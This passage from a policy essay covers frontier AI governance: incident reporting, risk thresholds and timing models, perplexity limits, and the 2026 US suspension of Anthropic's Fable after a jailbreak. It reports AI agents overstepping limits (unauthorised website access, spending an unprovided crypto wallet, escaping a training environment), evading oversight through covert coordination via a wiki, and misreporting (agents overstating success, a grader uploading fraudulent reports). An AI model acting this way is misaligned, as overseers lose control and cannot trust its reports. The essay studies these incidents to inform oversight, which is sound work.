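Outsiders exposed some of the other incidents. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board earlier in the year and that OpenAI stayed silent about it for weeks. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, identified the incident. Independent researchers then found more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission (Fortune, 2026).

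In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question to discuss in technical publications. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out a similar gap in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm.

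OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework on 16 September. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later.

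OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI system that graded its work did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another of the four, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. In the most recent of the 19 cases, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, which is a reason not to leave investigations to AI systems alone.

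These disclosures tell outsiders much more than they would otherwise know, but OpenAI decides which cases to include, how to rate them and what to leave out. It did not name the government website with the hospital data, so readers cannot tell whether that government knows about the incident. Voluntary disclosure also makes comparisons between developers misleading, because a company that publishes 19 cases may be less safe than one that publishes none, or it may only be more honest about its failures.

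### Deadlines, a common format and an investigation board

One proposal is to set legal deadlines for reporting, as some laws already do for certain harms. If OpenAI had had to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, Australia would have learned of it at least 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. For that, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep usable records. Governments would need to give developers a contact point that is staffed day and night.

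A common reporting format would let authorities compare incidents. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework with 29 criteria for this purpose. Its existing incident monitor relies on news coverage, which can be inaccurate. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an OECD entry generated by AI from a news article, lists the cloud company Modal among the companies breached. METR later reported that the agents had entered a workspace a customer rented from Modal, without compromising Modal's own infrastructure.

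METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. Twenty-five of them involved both overreach and deception. Most public databases lack the agent's written reasoning and other information needed to trace causes, because developers submit reports voluntarily and consider such material sensitive. A mandatory format could require the reasoning in a confidential section, along with the agent's instructions and the safeguards that were switched on.

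An independent investigation board could remove most of the limits on METR's work. It would choose its own questions and dates, order a developer to preserve its logs and the model, and interview staff. The developer could ask it to withhold trade secrets but could not edit its findings. Like the NTSB, the board would make recommendations and leave decisions to the permitting authority. It would have to be separate from that authority, because the authority might otherwise investigate its own mistake in approving the model. It would also need its own budget for computing power, which METR received free from OpenAI.

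Aviation also offers a model for incidents that cross borders. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that made the aircraft may take part. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation, and the United States would have helped it get evidence from OpenAI. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their incident reports and responses so that a discovery in one place helps protect others. It lists cross-border exchanges of risk information and joint exercises among the clearest gaps in current arrangements. Governments may be reluctant to share reports that reveal a weakness in their defences or a leading company's methods, but they could start by exchanging warnings about which systems are at risk and how to recognise an attack.

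### Would a duty to report backfire?

Companies that expect a report to bring fines and lawsuits may stop looking for incidents, and their staff may write less down. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records. If the deadline for reporting an incident started at discovery, it would put the least pressure on companies that had never searched their records.

The usual reply is to copy aviation by protecting developers that promptly report near misses, punishing those that conceal them, and leaving serious harm outside the protection. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but readers could often guess which of a few frontier developers a report was about. Developers would therefore need protection from penalties more than anonymity, although individual employees could still report in confidence. The objection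 also assumes that companies are candid when reporting is voluntary, and the wiki incident suggests that they sometimes are not.

Agencies could also receive more reports than they can read. Zhang's study of real coding sessions found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. If a developer's agents completed a million such sessions a day, a duty to report every case would produce about 20,000 reports a day.

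A workable rule would require immediate notice of serious incidents, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, and only regular counts of minor ones. The agency could then inspect a sample. Even the counts could give early warning. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind it and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both increased as the run went on. A duty to report counts would have required OpenAI to look for such behaviour earlier, during training.

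## How much risk is acceptable, and when should a society wait?

An authority can use test results and incident reports to estimate how dangerous a model is. It still has to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of the benefits, and whether to accept it now or wait until developers make the model safer. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines and chemicals make similar choices, but applying their rules to the same AI model would lead to different decisions.

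### Four kinds of decision rule

A fixed risk threshold allows an activity if its estimated risk is below a set level, whatever its benefits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Its staff use one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a practical benchmark.

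Aviation regulators worked out their limit from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that each had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. Each of those failures could therefore happen at most

10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

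times per flight hour, or once in a billion hours.

Frontier AI has no such record. It also has no obvious unit of exposure like the flight hour, so a limit of one in 10,000 means little until the authority specifies what it applies to. If ten developers each released five models a year, and each model had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the yearly risk would be about one in 200. A threshold also works only if assessors can tell whether a model exceeds it, and testers can seldom show that a failure is as rare as these limits require.

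Cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk. An authority using it weights the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best total, so it might accept a risk for a cancer cure that it would reject for a better video game. The authority must assign a value to every important outcome, even human extinction. The method also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, whether or not anyone compensates the person who loses.

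Precautionary rules are for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no excuse for putting off cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version permits early action, while a stronger one forbids an activity that might be catastrophic until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that bans carry risks too, so the strong version, applied consistently, would also forbid the ban. Its defenders can answer that extinction, unlike a ban, is irreversible.

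The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a substance already in use posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing an asbestos ban, and a court struck down most of it in 1991. Suppose that the limit for an AI model is a 1% risk and that competent estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. The developer cannot release the model if it has to prove that the risk is below 1%, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the risk is above 1%. Changing the limit to 0.5% or 2% would not alter either outcome.

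| Rule | What decision-makers need to know | Who bears the cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The probability of disaster, fairly precisely | The public, for any risk below the limit |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Probabilities and values for all important outcomes | Anyone exposed to the harm, even if others get the benefit |
| Strong precaution | Only that a catastrophe is plausible | People who would have gained from the activity |
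| Burden on developers | Whether the developer's evidence is good enough | Developers and their would-be customers |
| Burden on regulators | Whether the regulator's evidence is good enough | The public |

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers, because they hold most of the evidence and would otherwise gain by not collecting more. But a developer can never prove that a model is perfectly safe, so the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough.

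### When waiting is worth its cost

These rules mostly treat the choice as yes or no. A society can also wait, and cost-benefit reasoning gives a simple condition for when it should. Let *V* be the benefit if the AI system works well and *L* the loss if it causes a disaster. The risk of disaster is *p*<sub>0</sub> now and *p*<sub>t</sub> after a delay, and the delay itself costs *D*. The expected value of going ahead now is

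(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)*V* − *p*<sub>0</sub>*L*,

and the expected value of waiting is

(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)*V* − *p*<sub>t</sub>*L* − *D*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>)(*V* + *L*) > *D*.

*V* appears next to *L* because a disaster also destroys the benefit that the society would otherwise have had.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *L* is 1,000, and safety work during the delay reduces the risk from 2% to 1%. Then the left side is 0.01 × 1,100 = 11, so the society should wait if the delay costs less than 11. Going ahead at once is worth 98 − 20 = 78, and waiting is worth 99 − 10 = 89 before subtracting the cost of delay.

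Building the system at once, with an expected value of 78, is still much better than never building it, which has a value of zero. With these values, the system is worth building at any risk below *V*/(*V* + *L*), or about 9%. People who agree that a 2% risk is acceptable may therefore still have good reason to wait.

The same condition determines when to stop waiting. If the risk halves every year and society loses 4 from each year of delay, the first year of waiting gains 11, the second gains 5.5, and the third gains only 2.75, which is less than the loss. The society should therefore wait two years and then accept the remaining risk of 0.5%. If it waited for zero risk, it would wait forever, because repeated halving never brings the risk to zero.

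### How the answer can flip

If nobody uses the time to improve safety, the risk stays at 2% and the society loses from the delay without gaining anything. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 for a similar reason. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, because they can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is an informed judgment, but nobody has measured how far the risk would fall.

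Waiting can also fail if rivals continue. Suppose that a careful developer waits, and that with probability *r* a careless rival launches in the meantime a system with a 3% risk of the same disaster. The expected risk is then

1% × (1 − *r*) + 3% × *r* = 1% + 2% × *r*.

If *r* is one half, the risk is 2% and the delay has not reduced it. If *r* is higher, the careful developer has increased the risk by waiting. A government's ability to hold back rivals, especially those abroad, therefore matters as much as how well researchers use the time.

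Delay may also lead to deaths. If the loss from a year's delay is 5 in income and 8 in deaths that better medicine would have prevented, *D* is 13 and the society should go ahead. With real numbers, the balance could be close. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In a world of about 8 billion people, reducing the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay that achieved this would be worthwhile even if the AI system would have prevented every death from its first day. If the delay reduced the risk by only half a point, it would save 40 million lives, and would be worthwhile only if the system would have prevented fewer than about two-thirds of all deaths that year.

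### Bostrom's surgery patient

The daily death toll comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), which takes this kind of reasoning furthest. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. While other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He reasons that everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some great medical advance.

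Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Launching at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

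This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation compares only launching now with never launching, while Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting.

In those models, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement. The longest delays are best when progress is moderate, and most of these are still under ten years. The best delay is somewhat longer for people who discount the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives.

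Bostrom expects safety work to be most valuable just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. Safety progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year before it slows down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Amodei wants to slow down earlier. The two positions are closer if today's models already resemble the dangerous ones, because researchers can then make some of that rapid progress now.

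In another of Bostrom's models, which includes safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can justify a delay even when nobody makes the system safer. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the 2% risk reflects a 90% chance that the system is harmless and a 10% chance that it has a 20% risk of disaster. If a perfect test reveals which is true, the society launches the harmless system, worth 100, and rejects the dangerous one, whose expected value is 80 − 200 = −120. The expected value is then 90, compared with 78 for launching untested, so the test justifies a delay that reduces the expected value by up to 12. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government would find it hard to impose a pause once the system is ready, because the developer would have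 a finished product and strong commercial reasons to launch it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice on reaching the launch-ready stage better than it fits his advice to pause once there. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would cite it in support of acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not necessarily the correct view but could be part of a more complex one.

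How long to wait depends heavily on whom we count. If *L* in the earlier example includes everyone who would otherwise live in the future, it might be a million instead of 1,000. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth about 10,000, a hundred times the whole original benefit, which could justify a very long delay. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about future generations in 2003. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Whoever launches a superintelligent system is also choosing for everybody, unlike a heart patient, who chooses for one person.

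Less extreme assumptions can also favour accepting substantial risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may then fail to reduce total risk, for instance if they lead such an actor to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

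### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep control of it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that it called for a global ban, whereas the 2023 call was for a temporary pause.

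The statement takes a precautionary approach and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It sets no level of acceptable risk and no date, and it does not weigh the harm of delay. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, argues in its announcement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems without superintelligence. This partly answers Bostrom, because if narrower tools could find most of the new medicines, far fewer people would die from the delay.

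Someone would still have to decide when the conditions had been met. "Broad" could mean 70% of AI scientists or 95%, and a society would have to choose which scientists to ask. A strict definition could make a conditional ban permanent, while a loose one could let a temporary majority approve an irreversible step. Climate scientists took decades to agree, even with far better data. It is also unclear what would count as public consent, but requiring public buy-in at least reflects the fact that scientists have no special authority to decide which risks other people should run.

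### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to set these limits and to keep building AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

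Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so lower perplexity, like lower loss, means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits earlier in the month, for use alongside other measurements.

Moving in steps has an advantage over a single decision about superintelligence, because evidence from one level can inform the decision about the next. Shared limits also address the disadvantage a developer faces if it pauses while its rivals continue. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

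But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a developer that had to demonstrate its safeguards would bear a real burden of proof, but it is fair about the present, when no developer has to demonstrate anything. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is appropriate for a company, but it means that a public body would have to set that limit.

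### Anthropic's reply on perplexity

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on pretraining loss has three drawbacks.

A limit on loss misses what models learn after pretraining, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives one of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a capability index against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed much of the progress made between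 them.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because −log(0) is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need access to the training data and methods to catch subtler ones. Scores are also hard to compare between honest developers, because each divides text into pieces in its own way.

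Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase the danger as well as slow progress.

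It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a one-year perplexity limit would delay progress by about six months at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over so directly, especially once developers under a limit put all their effort into other methods.

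Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that progress might jump when the limit ended or somebody broke it, and that thieves could pass the unused methods to rivals. They still support the proposal because it would gain time now and others could improve the standard later. They would also prefer to limit research on pretraining methods.

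Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to measure. Lorica also wants more attention to how much of the work of building new models AI does and to whether monitoring is improving. An authority could use loss as an early warning and base permission on tests of the finished model, so that a developer could not escape the limit by doing well on one measure alone.

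A society must also decide who should choose the limits. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, was winning the race and preparing to go public. The form of the limit affects who benefits, because a common ceiling on capability would let rivals catch up with the leader, whereas a common limit on the rate of improvement would protect its lead.

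### The case for not slowing down

Those who want to press ahead believe delay harms real people. AI already helps scientists make discoveries and find treatments, and for someone with an incurable disease, waiting is no safer than continuing. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, favours a slower pace but takes this argument seriously. OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly because countries need it to defend themselves against cyberattacks. It also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which might increase if only a few developers were permitted.

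On this view, slowing AI development could also increase the danger. Near-superintelligent systems might spread the means to make biological weapons or set off a major war, and a long pause at that stage would prolong exposure to those risks. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If democracies hold back, authoritarian states may also develop such systems first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing this concern about authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and the belief that developers can build it safely.

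These arguments are strongest against a long halt by a few countries, and weaker against a short delay that binds all the leading developers and ends when they meet stated conditions. Amodei accepts several of these arguments but still wants to slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because more capable agents, if as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. Opponents of even a short delay have to argue that it would add little safety or that governments would fail to end it.

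The US government has mostly sided with those who want to press ahead. After President Trump met technology executives on 29 September 2026, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The resulting White House accord committed developers to setting safety standards and encouraged them to admit outside evaluators. But where developers police themselves, each one estimates the risk of its own model and decides for everyone whether to accept it. Anyone who objects has to prove the danger without seeing most of the evidence.

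## What makes a decision to permit or forbid legitimate?

People who lose by a decision do not see it as legitimate just because a government made it. When the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want governments to have that power but objected to how officials had used it.

### Who had a say, how, and with what result

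The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who had a say in the decision, usually through representatives whom voters can remove. Output legitimacy comes from results, because people have reason to accept a decision that works. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the procedure used to reach the decision. In a fair and open procedure, officials announce the standard in advance, hear the people affected, give reasons and allow an appeal.

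Strength in one source of legitimacy can make up for weakness in another. Central bankers are unelected, but they work within a mandate from the legislature, explain their decisions and answer for the inflation that follows.

Decisions about frontier AI strain all three. Few voters can tell whether a flaw in a model's safeguards is serious, which is a reason to leave the matter to experts. But experts have no special authority over the risks that other people run. As the philosopher David Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Hearings also take time, during which attackers may be using the model. Officials who publish their full reasons for blocking a model may show attackers how to misuse it.

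Urgency and secrecy justify fewer departures from normal procedure than officials may want. An emergency justifies acting before a hearing, but not skipping the hearing altogether. Officials may have to keep a method of attack secret, but they can usually still publish the standard they applied, the name of the person who decided and when the decision expires.

### The order of 2 June and the directive of 12 June

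President Trump first postponed an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmer one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up the classified process for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities and invited developers to give the government early access to them. The section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

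Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report that its researchers had "jailbroken" Fable, or got around its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts.

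On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that on a call at 1 p.m., officials gave it 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

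The department relied on export-control law, which, according to Lawfare, nobody had previously enforced against access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers this novel because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The government could answer that rivals can train their own model on a large number of the model's replies, though the essay finds that existing rules do not favour that argument.

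On 23 June, a customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Three days later, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks.

Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for testing. DW reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited commitments by Anthropic as the reason for lifting the restrictions.

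### The government's defence and Anthropic's objection

Officials argued that they had faced an immediate danger and an uncooperative company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and a senior official said the company did not take requests for a fix seriously enough. If that is accurate, waiting for a hearing could have exposed hospitals and banks to attack. A White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified, according to *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*.

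Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later found that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. It also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's launch (*They screwed us*, 2026).

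Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says the company did not pay her, read the report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency.

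Officials gave several reasons for the directive, and each implied a different remedy. One reason was a jailbreak, which would need to be fixed. One official told Axios that the government had to harden its own security systems first, which would take time. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a third concern, which would require better checks on users, though Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks. If the government had publicly stated its reasons, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and everyone else would have had a way to judge whether lifting the controls made sense.

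Without such a statement, even informed observers could not identify the motive. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the decision was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this case arbitrary because officials had no formal tests or agreed threshold. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the directive the same preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed,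 with even less process.

On a strict reading, the directive did not breach the order, because the disclaimer limits only one section and the Commerce Department acted under different laws. But companies had planned their releases on the understanding that review was voluntary. They could not have learned from any published rule that a jailbreak of this kind would lead to a ban.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

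OpenAI changed its plans two weeks after the directive. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users. The government cleared a broad launch in July.

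No law required OpenAI to wait, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight may not feel free to refuse a request. OpenAI's consent is therefore weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. They explained it to selected companies in meetings but did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the text on 1 September. The group's complaint is that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

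The government refused on 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 identify trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority. Officials said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also relied on commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president.

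Some of that secrecy is reasonable. A list of the organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and publishing the NSA's tests would make them easier to pass. Withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to justify, since a company has to know a rule to follow it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that mostly big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer therefore has to prepare for a review whose terms its largest competitors already know.

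### Favouritism and retaliation

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that outsiders could not detect it if an administration abused such a system. For example, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the author, Adam Conner, works for a think tank that opposes the administration. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

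A court has already found that the administration retaliated against Anthropic in an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, the president and the defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, barred defence contractors from dealing with it and declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government should have heard from the company first. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three measures.

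The ruling makes the fear of retaliation more than speculation, although it does not cover the June directive or prove anything about the motive for it. It also shows how slow courts can be, since it came on 27 August, exactly six months after the first of the measures. After such a delay, a company that wins may regain the right to sell a model that customers no longer want.

### Ways to authorise the choice

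The June episode was weak on all three sources of legitimacy. Voters had elected the president, but Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models. The procedure was mostly secret, and nobody outside government can tell whether the directive prevented any harm. Other institutions could do better on one or more of these, though each has drawbacks.

| Who decides | Why people might accept the result | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
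|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | Too slow to rule on individual models |
| Independent agency with judicial review | It applies published rules, gives reasons and can lose in court | Voters have little direct influence, and companies may capture it |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary people, chosen at random, hear the evidence first | Nobody can vote its members out, and organisers choose what they hear |
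| Referendum | Every voter can take part | It reduces the choice to yes or no |

A legislature is best suited to questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what, because people can campaign against its answers and vote for someone else. Members of Congress have introduced bills to replace the secret framework with a statute, but in the autumn of 2026 the executive was still acting without one.

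An agency can then apply the law to individual models, and a court can check that the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision. Secret evidence makes this harder, but courts can deal with it. In some British national-security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the person it concerns, although the two generally cannot discuss it afterwards. An American judge could examine a report like Amazon's in private, with a similar advocate for the developer.

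Emergency orders could also expire automatically. If an agency needed a judge's approval to block a model for more than 14 days, the June directive would have lapsed on 26 June unless officials had shown a judge their evidence and won approval. Conner proposes a similar temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

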